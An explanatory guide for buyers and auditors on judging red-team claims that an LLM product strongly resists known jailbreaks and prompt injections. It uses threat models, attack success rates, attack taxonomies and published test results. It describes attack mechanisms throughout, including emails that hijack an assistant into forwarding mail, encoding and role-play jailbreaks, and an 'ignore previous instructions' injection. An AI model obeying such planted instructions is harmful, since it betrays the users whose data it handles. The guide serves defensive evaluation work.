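# How to judge a red-team claim of "strong resistance" to known prompt attacks

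## What a claim of strong resistance says

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that respond to text with text. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and, increasingly, agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can read a mailbox, browse the web or execute code. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. Many also add filters, or classifiers (separate programs that flag suspect messages), or limit the tools a model may use. Each of these measures is a defence. Attackers look for ways round the defences, and developers hire people or build programs to look for them first. The public often hears only that a red team attacked the system and found it strongly resistant to known attacks. An assessor, who may be a buyer, an auditor, a regulator or a researcher, then has to decide how much weight to give that claim.

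### The attacks, and how testers count them

A jailbreak is a way for a model's user to prompt it into doing something its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a user who wants instructions for making a poison might present the request as part of a novel's plot. Some jailbreaks lead only to minor misbehaviour, while others make a model much more dangerous, so Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has drafted a scale for grading their severity.

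In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. The injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the chat, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore the price list. It is indirect when the instructions are in an email, a web page or the output of a tool. For example, a stranger might send an email containing a line that tells the recipient's AI assistant to forward the inbox. The user is then the victim, and may never notice the line. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) connect the danger to the spread of agents that process emails, documents and code from outside. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an account of Microsoft's own testing, say the underlying weakness is that LLMs often struggle to tell a system's instructions from a user's data.

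Direct and indirect injection can give very different results on one model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable variant of GPT-5.6, had a failure rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for attacks hidden in content that agents process. The figures come from different tests, so the ratio between them means little. But a vendor who claims resistance to "prompt injection" without saying which kind could be referring to either figure.

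Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. A bank might pay outside specialists to spend two weeks trying to make its chatbot reveal another customer's balance. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to American military simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the Soviet side. The paper also distinguishes red teaming from benchmark testing, which means running a fixed set of items and computing a score. It compares benchmark testing to running existing software tests, and red teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. A vendor who replays a stored list of old attacks has done something closer to benchmarking, even if the vendor calls it red teaming.

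An attack technique is one method of attack, whatever its wording. For example, writing a forbidden request in base64, a standard way to encode data as letters and digits, is one technique. An attack class is a group of techniques that work by the same mechanism, so base64 belongs with every other method that hides a request in an encoding, including pictures built out of typed characters. New classes continue to appear. An early version of GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, found a class of direct injections in which the planted text imitates the target model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on the older GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. A claim about "known attack classes" written before that discovery could not have covered this class. Researchers also don't share one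 list of classes. Verma and colleagues group attacks by the access an attacker needs, and they describe earlier surveys that grouped them by type of harm or by method.

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried, so 3 successes in 200 attempts give 1.5%. To interpret a rate, readers need to know what the tester counted. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, but attackers who had up to 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. A vendor could correctly report either number. OpenAI averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts when it reports attack success rates, but it counts scenarios when it compares GPT-Red with human red-teamers against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful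 attack in 84% of those scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. Every such figure also depends on the scorer, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded.

### How developers word the claim in 2026

Some claims grade a model's resistance in words, but there is no agreed threshold for "strong". In July 2026 Meta wrote that its model Muse Spark 1.1 "demonstrates strong robustness against misuse requests", based on AgentHarm, a test in which a user asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks with its tools. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the model's attack success rate as 3.4%, against 20.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Muse Spark 1.1 did worse than two of its three rivals on that measure, but Meta had a reason for the praise, because its model also refused fewer harmless requests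 than those two. VentureBeat, writing about the models of 2025, used "strongest resistance" for an attack success rate of 4.7%. OpenAI's description of GPT-5.6 as "highly resistant to GPT‑Red's attacks" is more useful than either because it names the attacker.

A score on a named benchmark is more informative. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers allowed up to 15 attempts had a 2.0% success rate against Claude Opus 5 and a 16.5% success rate against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer. This result specifies the attempt limit and compares models on the same test. However, developers do not publish such scores in a common form. A VentureBeat table comparing their safety documents shows that Anthropic gives results for Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, OpenAI gives one score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks, and Google gives no injection benchmark for Gemini 3.x. The headline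 percentages in these documents therefore often measure different things.

The remaining form is a report that testers searched for a long time and found nothing. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that an external bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find, had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. A universal jailbreak is one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though sources set the threshold differently. A report can also measure effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Reports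 like these describe the testers' effort, which a success rate leaves out. But a search that found no universal jailbreak may have found many jailbreaks that work on fewer requests.

### From failed attacks to a secure system

Whatever its wording, a claim of resistance invites readers to run together three statements of very different strength.

The claim "the tested attacks failed" is about the past. It is true if the testers kept a complete record and the scorer made no mistakes. It covers only the test set, meaning the attacks the testers tried with the harmful goals they tried them on.

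"Attacks of the tested classes fail" is a prediction that covers wordings nobody has written yet and techniques that share a mechanism with the tested ones. Most buyers hope for at least this much. If testers draw varied examples from a class and all of them fail, another example from that class will probably fail too. But results can change when the attacker works differently. In April 2026 Meta tested the first Muse Spark on a benchmark of requests that break its content policy. Under single-turn attacks, where the attacker sends one message and gets one reply, the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Against an automated attacker that adapted over several turns, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* records an attack success rate of 44.6% for Muse Spark, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4. Someone who saw only the single-turn results would have missed this difference.

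Known attacks can also be too weak to test a strong model. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how attacks carried over from one model to another after a public contest. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. An attack that became known because it broke a weak model will therefore probably fail against a strong one, so a zero success rate on a list of such attacks can look impressive while being weak evidence of resistance.

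The claim "the system is secure" covers every attack, including those nobody has invented. No finite test can establish it, and the record gives little reason to assume it. In the contest that CAISI describes, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts at indirect injection against 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least once. Schneier welcomes the progress on specific cases but holds that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible. A defence can also work in one case and fail in a closely related one. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a model that usually refused requests for illegal content typed as text but often complied when testers laid the same kind of instruction over a picture. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on the biological misuse its developer had worked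 to block, and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

Journalists generalize from test results as readily as vendors do. Anthropic reported that attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 had a success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios, and The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is good and "may" is a fair hedge, but "solved" refers to browser attacks in general, and the result supports a claim only about those 129 scenarios and perhaps others like them. The Decoder also reported in the same article that attackers had a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's broader test.

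### The email assistant

Suppose a vendor sells an AI assistant that handles a company's email, and claims in its sales material that the assistant "showed strong resistance to known attack classes" in red-team testing. The vendor discloses nothing more. This is a familiar type of claim, a verbal grade given without identifying the attacker or test set or reporting any numbers.

In the vendor's unpublished test, the red team made 1,000 attempts, using 50 wordings of each of 20 attack techniques. All attempts were in English and single-turn, so no attacker could follow up on a refusal. An automatic scorer, a program that labels each attempt a success or a failure, recorded no successes. The attack success rate per attempt was therefore 0%.

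The vendor has not lied, but the brochure claims more than the test showed. A thousand attempts is a respectable number, and a system that had fallen to a tenth of them would plainly have been worse. But the vendor knows only that a program recorded no successes, and even "the tested attacks failed" assumes that the program was right each time. "Known attack classes" is a broader claim, and the twenty techniques might belong to a dozen classes or to three. The figures also do not show whether any attempt arrived inside an email, which is the obvious way to attack a product that reads mail from strangers. The test was also limited to single-turn attacks. Cisco (2026), which sells security products and so has an interest in the answer, ran multi-turn attacks on a set of frontier models and found none that withstood them all. The lowest attack success rate was 7.89%.

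A buyer who sees only the brochure knows none of this, and may well read the claim as a promise that the assistant is safe to connect to the company's mail. To find out what the claim does support, the assessor first restates it so that a test could refute it. This requires a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and of what the defence promises against that attacker. The assessor then checks which attacks the test set covers and whether the attackers revised their attacks in response to the defence, and calculates how low a true attack success rate a result such as 0 out of 1,000 can support. Next, the assessor accounts for whatever the vendor excluded and for the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the defence is in place, including everything the red team never tested. If the vendor refuses to hand over the threat model or the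 test set, the assessor must decide how much to trust the claim without them.

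## Restating the claim so that a test could refute it

The vendor's claim that its email assistant "showed strong resistance to known attack classes" is compatible with almost any test result. If an attack succeeds next month, the vendor can reply that the attack belonged to a new class, or that one success in thousands of attempts still counts as strong resistance. Either reply might be honest, but a buyer cannot base any particular decision on a claim that no result could refute.

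### Why a defence needs a threat model

Image-recognition researchers ran into this problem before chatbot developers did. They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err, such as a road sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Many groups proposed defences, and other groups soon showed that most of them did not work. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) attribute this largely to the difficulty of evaluating security. They advise starting with the threat model, which they treat as part of the defence. A scientific claim has to be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it, and they argue that a defence proposed without a threat model is often either unfalsifiable or trivially falsifiable.

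A claim of "strong resistance" can't be refuted if the system's designers can dismiss every successful attack as one they never meant to stop. If readers take it to cover every attacker, refuting it is trivial and teaches nothing, because someone who can alter the model's stored parameters will beat any defence. The claim about the email assistant can go wrong in both ways. A thief with an employee's password can read the mail whatever the assistant does, and no sensible buyer would blame the vendor for that. But without a threat model, the claim doesn't distinguish the thief from a stranger whose email takes control of the assistant.

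A threat model covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Goals matter because not every error is harmful. The owner of a malware filter worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless, but may not care if an attacker can get a harmless one blocked. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule that designers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

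Capabilities need a limit, and image researchers have a convenient one. They let the attacker turn a picture x into another picture x′ only if the distance D(x, x′) between the two stays below some small number ε. For example, the rule might be that no pixel may change by more than a set amount. Robustness then becomes a definite quantity. If f is the classifier, y the correct label and L a measure of error, it is the average over all pictures of

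max L(f(x′), y), taken over every x′ with D(x, x′) < ε,

which is the worst error that any permitted change can cause. A tester who finds a damaging x′ knows that the worst case is at least that bad. A tester who finds none does not know how bad the worst case is, because the search may have missed it.

A stated limit also protects the vendor. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the designers' stated threat model. If the designers claimed that their defence withstands changes up to a certain size, a larger change that fools the classifier may be well worth publishing, but it does not contradict their claim.

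### Why "strong" is hard to refute

Even with a threat model, a successful attack can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, as Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. Security means that certain bad things will never happen, and the absence of problems so far is consistent with a flaw that nobody has found. Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That neither showed that the password was secure nor refuted anyone who thought somebody would guess it eventually.

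Critics of AI systems can make the same mistake. If a sceptic predicts that someone will eventually break the email assistant but gives no date, no period without a successful attack can refute the prediction. An assessor should ask the sceptic for conditions too.

A vendor can make a refutable claim by asserting that its defences are enough to stop a given attacker under definite conditions. Herley distinguishes the claim that a measure is sufficient for security from the claim that it is necessary. A single successful attack refutes a claim of sufficiency, but no observation can refute a claim of necessity, because that would take a system known to be secure without the measure. Herley's example of an indefinite condition is "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", which can be stretched to fit any outcome.

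"Strong" is vague in the same way. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that a red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT chatbot. That result would refute a claim that the safeguards hold for ten hours against such a team, but not a claim that they hold for one. Readers could disagree about whether it refutes "strong resistance", because the phrase doesn't specify how long the safeguards must hold.

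A vendor could instead define strength by a measurement. Herley notes that one can call a password more secure the more guesses it withstands, and check this with a cracking program. This measures only resistance to guessing, so it is relevant to actual break-ins only if attackers guess passwords. Likewise, "about six hours" describes a chatbot's safeguards better than "strong" does, but it covers only how they held up against one team using its own methods.

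### Six slots to fill

An assessor can put any claim of resistance into one form: an attacker with this access and this knowledge of the defence, who spends no more than this budget, will not get this version of the system to do this harm, as judged by this test. Four of the six details to fill in come from Carlini and colleagues, who describe an attacker by goals, knowledge and capabilities; here, access and budget count as separate capabilities. The other two, the test of success and the system version, are added because a commercial language model gives open-ended answers and its developer can change it overnight. Both are easier to settle for an image classifier, which labels an image either correctly or incorrectly and which researchers can keep unchanged on their own machines.

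The harm should be an event that an observer could recognize, such as "the assistant sends company mail to an outsider." "Misuse" is too vague to test. Access means where the attacker's text enters the system and what else the attacker can reach. A user can type into the chat, a stranger may only be able to send an email, and someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has released) can alter the model itself. Knowledge means what the attackers knew about the system's filters and training. A vendor who follows Kerckhoffs' principle will assume that they knew how everything worked.

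The budget has to specify the attacker's skill as well as attempts, time and money. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's dollar estimates, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models with 1,000 attacks that a program assembled at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer assembled from the same components. The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, a SpaceXAI model, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's attacks included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. A limit of 1,000 attempts therefore means little unless the vendor also states who made them. A limit in dollars also depends on the attacker, since FAR.AI's figures apply to someone using FAR.AI's own tools, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges.

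A test of the claim needs to define what counts as a successful attempt and how many successes would refute the claim. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain. They judge each attempt with three automated scorers, which check that the answer complies, is relevant, and contains enough of the harmful content. Compared with human labels on 600 examples, the scorers wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless or failed responses and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. At those rates, an attack that actually worked on 80% of requests would be measured at about 62% and would not count as universal. A scorer that misses many jailbreaks makes a model look more resistant than it is, so an assessor should ask for the scorer's error rates along with the result.

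The last slot should give the version, the date and the settings. Timm and colleagues report the week they tested each model and its reasoning level, which controls how much the model deliberates before it answers, because higher levels generally make a model harder to jailbreak. The version matters because a new one can resist attacks better in one domain and no better in others. The red-teamer's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. *Towards a Science of Trust* (Pavlovic, 2015) argues that every security claim has a lifetime, as every cryptographic key does. Without a date, a buyer cannot tell how much of that lifetime has passed.

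### One sentence, two claims

The brochure for the email assistant fills none of the six slots, so readers can fill them as they like. The table fills them in two ways. Claim A stays close to the vendor's test, on the assumption that the testers typed their attacks into the chat. Claim B is based on what a company has most reason to fear when it connects the assistant to its mail.

| Slot | Claim A | Claim B |
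|---|---|---|
| Harm | The assistant writes text that the vendor's policy forbids | The assistant sends company mail to an outsider without the user's request |
| Access | A user types one message, in English | A stranger sends emails to the user's inbox |
| Knowledge of the defence | None | Knows how the filter works and has a copy of the product to practise on |
| Budget | 1,000 attempts with 20 published techniques | One skilled person for two weeks |
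| Test of success | The vendor's scorer labels the reply a success; more than 10 successes refute the claim | A message arrives at an address the tester controls; one success refutes the claim |
| Version and settings | The release tested in March, with sending switched off | The release now on sale, with sending switched on |

Claim A may well be true. The vendor's scorer recorded no successes in 1,000 attempts, and another tester could repeat the exercise to see whether the count stays at ten or below. Suppose a customer then hires a consultant to test Claim B, and on the ninth day one of her emails gets the assistant to forward a contract to her. That would refute Claim B but not Claim A. Because the brochure's sentence could mean either claim, the vendor could keep printing it despite the consultant's result.

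The truth of Claim A is not evidence for Claim B, because the two concern different harms and different attack routes. Claims that differ only in the attacker's strength are more closely related. Carlini and colleagues observe that resistance to attackers who know everything about a system implies resistance to attackers who know nothing about it, but not the reverse. Similarly, resistance to an attacker with a larger budget implies resistance to one with a smaller budget, but not the reverse. So if a vendor will commit to only one claim, the assessor should ask for one that covers the best informed and best funded attacker the buyer realistically faces.

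The assessor should therefore fill the slots first, starting from the loss that would hurt the buyer, and then ask the vendor to accept or correct the result. If the vendor will sign Claim A but not Claim B, that is useful information for the buyer. The assessor should account for everything the agreed wording leaves out as an exclusion. If a test later refutes the agreed claim, the vendor can repair the defence or narrow the claim. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) treats this as normal and proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. Narrowing is honest if the vendor publishes the new wording, but after several rounds the remaining claim may no longer cover anything worth paying for.

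### How much the slots change the result

Restating the claim this way is worth the trouble because records from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that how well attacks work depends on how the slots are filled. In his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the red team that spent six hours on ChatGPT, used the time his experts need to find a universal jailbreak as his measure throughout. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts such a jailbreak as successful only if it extracts forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give it. The team has found one that meets this test for every system it has tested.

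The gap between five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harms came from a single model, so only the harm slot changed. Davies also compared recent models from different developers, and his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some and about five hours for others. According to the institute's written account, the requests in this comparison all concerned biological misuse. Attackers who hold an open-weight model can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off any filters around it, and according to the published summary of *State of Jailbreaks*, such models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The largest difference is between two leading systems released six months apart. The first was jailbroken in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours and a newly invented attack, roughly 40 times the effort.

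The comparison between harms is the cleanest, because the model stayed the same. The comparison between open and closed models does not separate the effect of access from the effect of how much each developer had put into safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute notes that attack times for open-weight models resemble those for the less well defended closed models. The institute does not name the two systems behind the 40-fold difference, so readers cannot tell how much of it comes from a newer version and how much from a different developer. Each comparison also rests on very few models. Davies calls time a rough metric, and a novice would take far longer than his experts. Still, day-to-day variation in a red team's performance is unlikely to explain differences of tenfold or more.

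Davies attributes the pattern to where developers have focused their effort. A company worried about biological weapons may build a separate filter for biological requests, but that filter doesn't block harmful requests on other topics. A model's general ability is also a poor guide to its resistance. Across models in a public attack contest, the institute found that scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Even one category of harm can be too broad for the harm slot, because the testers found that models sometimes answered particular malicious requests directly, without a jailbreak, in a category that was otherwise defended. A vendor who builds an email assistant on a leading model might therefore honestly quote its developer's good results on biological misuse, and the buyer would still not know how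 well the assistant protects the mailbox.

### Whether anyone can define the harm

There is a serious objection to the whole procedure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models do not lend themselves to the precise threat models that image researchers used. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change produces the wrong label, but a jailbreak succeeds if the output is harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Testers usually leave the judgment of harm to another language model, which may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, or may itself be fooled by the attack. A vendor could even use the same judge as its own filter, and the system would then score perfectly by definition. The attacks have no natural limit either, since any text might be one, including a request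 to repeat a harmful passage, which produces harmful text but exposes no new weakness.

Most of this is right, and it rules out the kind of exact quantity that the ε limit made possible, but a claim can be refutable without being formal. If a model gives a stranger workable instructions for a nerve agent, it has failed on any definition its developer could defend, and disputes about borderline answers do not change that. People can also agree reasonably well on less dramatic cases. Two people who independently labelled the same responses for Timm and colleagues reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the labellers were not subject experts, and the outside experts who reviewed the requests partly disagreed about which chemical and explosives requests were workable and harmful. An assessor should expect more agreement about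 the harm slot in some domains than in others.

A partial threat model is still useful because a failure under it also refutes broader claims. Carlini and colleagues concede that the pixel limit is highly restrictive and does not match real attackers, but they argue that a classifier that fails even there will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks. The same applies if the assistant's vendor claims only that no stranger will get company mail out of the current release with 100 emails in English. If that claim holds, the buyer has learned about only a small part of what they care about, but a failure would also refute any broader claim of resistance to strangers' emails. Rando and colleagues take a similar position, recommending that scientific work concentrate on narrow, well-defined problems.

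Their objection also has less force for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. They observe that an injection often has a clear goal, such as making the model send an email, so testers can measure success directly. Testers can check Claim B by looking in the mailbox where the contract would arrive, without having to judge harmfulness. The variety of possible emails is still unlimited. Nobody can list the permitted ones, but the budget slot can limit the attacker's time and money instead. This is a weaker limit than ε, because two weeks of one person's work may explore the possibilities well or badly. In 2025 Rando and colleagues judged that human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. OpenAI's GPT-Red has since beaten human red-teamers in the company's own comparison, so choosing a human or a machine attacker can now change the outcome in either direction.

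A better definition cannot answer the part of the objection that concerns the product's version. Rando and colleagues point out that developers of closed models often change them without announcing it, so researchers cannot be sure which system they are testing. A buyer can ask the vendor to identify each release and give notice when the model or its filters change. If the vendor refuses, it can dismiss any failed test by saying that the product has since changed, which makes the claim unfalsifiable again.

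## Checking which attacks the test set covers

Once the vendor and the assessor agree on the wording of a claim, the assessor has to check whether the test set could have refuted it. The brochure for the email assistant mentions only "known attack classes". The phrase has no definite meaning until the vendor states who knew the attacks, when, and which scheme it used to classify them.

### Known to whom, and sorted how

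"Known" might mean published, known to the vendor, or known to likely attackers. MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks, uses the first sense. Version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark applies widely shared public attacks (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate Security*). A defence could stop all of those and still fail against an attack that criminals keep to themselves or one that a developer has found but not announced. For example, OpenAI presumably knew about the class of attacks that GPT-Red discovered, in which planted text imitates the target's reasoning, before outside testers did.

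The test set's date matters because lists of attacks become outdated. Goel and colleagues call their results a snapshot of October 2025, and MLCommons plans regular updates to add new techniques. A vendor who still used the 2025 list a year later could truthfully write "known attack classes" in its brochure without having tested newer techniques.

The number of classes depends on the taxonomy, the scheme for sorting attacks. Goel and colleagues divide text jailbreaks into three groups: templates, which wrap a harmful request in prepared text; encodings; and optimization, in which a program searches for text that works. The MLCommons guide to the same benchmark lists role-playing, misdirection, encoding and cross-language attacks. Cisco's taxonomy has headings such as instruction manipulation, obfuscation and token exploitation. Timm and colleagues build attacks from a list of components,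 which divides them differently again. A vendor could therefore truthfully describe the same 20 techniques as two classes or as ten.

### The MLCommons taxonomy

In February 2026, MLCommons published a taxonomy of single-turn jailbreaks meant to make coverage claims comparable. MLCommons criticizes earlier tests for relying on informal collections of attacks and for grouping attacks by outcome. Its taxonomy groups them by mechanism, so two requests for the same poison go in different categories if one is encoded in base64 and the other uses role-play.

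Each attack goes into exactly one category at the lowest level, and the rules for splitting categories are consistent at every level, so two testers should label the same attack the same way. Testers need to select attacks by set criteria rather than convenience, and each attack needs a documented mechanism and recorded settings so that they can reproduce it exactly. Since one mechanism can take many surface forms, MLCommons recommends several variants per category and a written rule for choosing them.

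The single-category rule makes counts reproducible, but it can hide combinations. *PIPETTE*, a study of prompt injection (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), points out that one injection can use several strategies at once. A vendor might test personas and encodings separately and count both categories as covered without ever trying an encoded request inside a persona. MLCommons also presents the taxonomy as groundwork, not a benchmark, and has yet to implement attacks across every branch.

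The larger problem for the email assistant is that this taxonomy covers jailbreaks that a user types in a single message, but not instructions that a stranger hides in an email. Testers of prompt injection have fewer resources. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *PIArena* that the field lacked a unified evaluation platform, and that many defences first reported as effective later proved less robust. An assessor can use the MLCommons method for the email assistant, but will need a different list of attacks.

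### Listing the classes

The assessor should start by asking for the attack classes, the techniques in each, and a separate result for each technique. A vendor may reasonably refuse to share the attack texts. MLCommons keeps the attack strings in its jailbreak benchmark secret to protect the benchmark's integrity and avoid helping malicious users, but it names the families of attack. A vendor can do the same at little risk.

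Separate results for each technique matter because a defence can stop one completely and do little against another. He and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a classifier that discards any email or document it flags, in front of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They ran five static injection techniques on 420 cases each. Two never succeeded, including one that told the model to ignore its previous instructions. A third, which imitated the format of the agent's tools, succeeded in 31.2% of cases. A vendor who had tried only the two that failed could have reported no successes in 840 attempts.

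An average over all techniques can also mislead, because it depends on how many prompts of each kind were used. In Cisco's single-turn tests, the most effective kind, "Imposter AI", succeeded 37.5% of the time across all models, while some rarely used kinds hardly ever worked. A vendor who adds more weak prompts will lower its average attack success rate without improving its defence. The assessor should also check how many attempts each result is based on. Cisco made about five multi-turn attacks per model in most of its content categories, so those rates move in steps of about 20 percentage points, and Cisco warns against treating them as precise.

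### Counting techniques instead of prompts

Suppose a vendor says its red team found 7,000 successful attacks and trained the product to resist them. Many of those attacks may be the same trick in different words, so a large count doesn't guarantee thorough testing. He et al. investigated how informative such counts are.

The researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B. Each tool trains a language model to write injections by rewarding it when an injection succeeds. Both were run on the same 560 practice cases, each of which paired a user's task with an attacker's task. PISmith hijacked Qwen3-4B in 68.75% of the cases and collected 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33.39% and collected 4,282.

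The researchers then retrained Qwen3-4B on each collection and attacked the two versions with three methods that were not used in training either one. They scored each version by the method that succeeded most often against it. Attackers hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 cases (47.5%), compared with 11 of 40 (27.5%) for the version trained on the smaller one.

This is a small sample, and the result was less clear when the researchers varied the training method and the model. With the same training method on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the larger collection again gave the weaker defence, but only slightly, with 11 successful attacks against 10. With a method that trains the model to copy correct behaviour, the larger collection did worse on Llama (8 successful attacks against 6) and better on Qwen3-4B (5 against 6). Chance could easily explain differences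 this small. The researchers had also picked the 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the percentages describe known weak spots and would probably be lower across ordinary tasks.

He and colleagues think repetition is at least part of the explanation. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as announcing that the user's task is already complete, its training favours using that trick again. Both tools have a mechanism to encourage variety, but it responds to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool could satisfy it by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

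To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection worked, and reduced the descriptions to 32 recurring components. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well these components accounted for a type of attack that neither tool had been shown. For attacks on Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising early even though its collection kept growing. This supports the explanation, but another language model assigned the scores, and the researchers have not checked them against human judgment. They do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause.

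Large collections are not bad in themselves, but the number of attacks was a poor guide to the quality of the defence. The researchers' own tool, which earns an extra reward when it succeeds with a new technique, collected 8,299 injections against Qwen3-4B, more than either rival. After the same kind of training, attackers hijacked the model in only 8 of the 40 cases.

The experiment was about attacks used for training, but the same reasoning applies to attacks used for testing. Fifty rewordings of one trick mostly test the defence against that trick and give less statistical information than fifty independent attacks would. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, which reported the study in November 2026, recommends asking vendors how many distinct techniques they covered. An assessor should also ask who decided that the techniques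 were distinct, since a vendor could count every new wording as a technique.

### Conditions the test left out

A test set can include every attack class on a respected list and still omit the conditions in which attackers work. An assessor should check whether it includes conversations of several turns, languages other than English, images, and text that reaches the model through its tools. The access slot in the restated claim determines which of these matter. For example, an assistant that cannot open images does not need tests with images.

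In May 2026, Cisco published a study comparing single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 proprietary models. It sent each model 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in all. It also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request, split it into harmless-looking parts, adopt a persona or escalate gradually. The table gives the attack success rates that Cisco reported or that can be calculated from the differences it reported. The single-turn rate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SC Media.

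| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2% to 3.6% | 13.0% to 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
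| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |

The other two models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, had multi-turn rates of 12.2% and 12.6%.

The ranking changes between the two columns. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest single-turn rate of the 15 models and the lowest multi-turn rate. Gemini 3 Pro resisted single prompts far better than Nova Micro but did far worse in conversation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar single-turn results, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Extra turns usually help the attacker. In an earlier Cisco evaluation of eight open-weight models, multi-turn rates were two to ten times the single-turn rates. The three Nova models are exceptions, so an assessor can't estimate a missing multi-turn result by multiplying the single-turn one.

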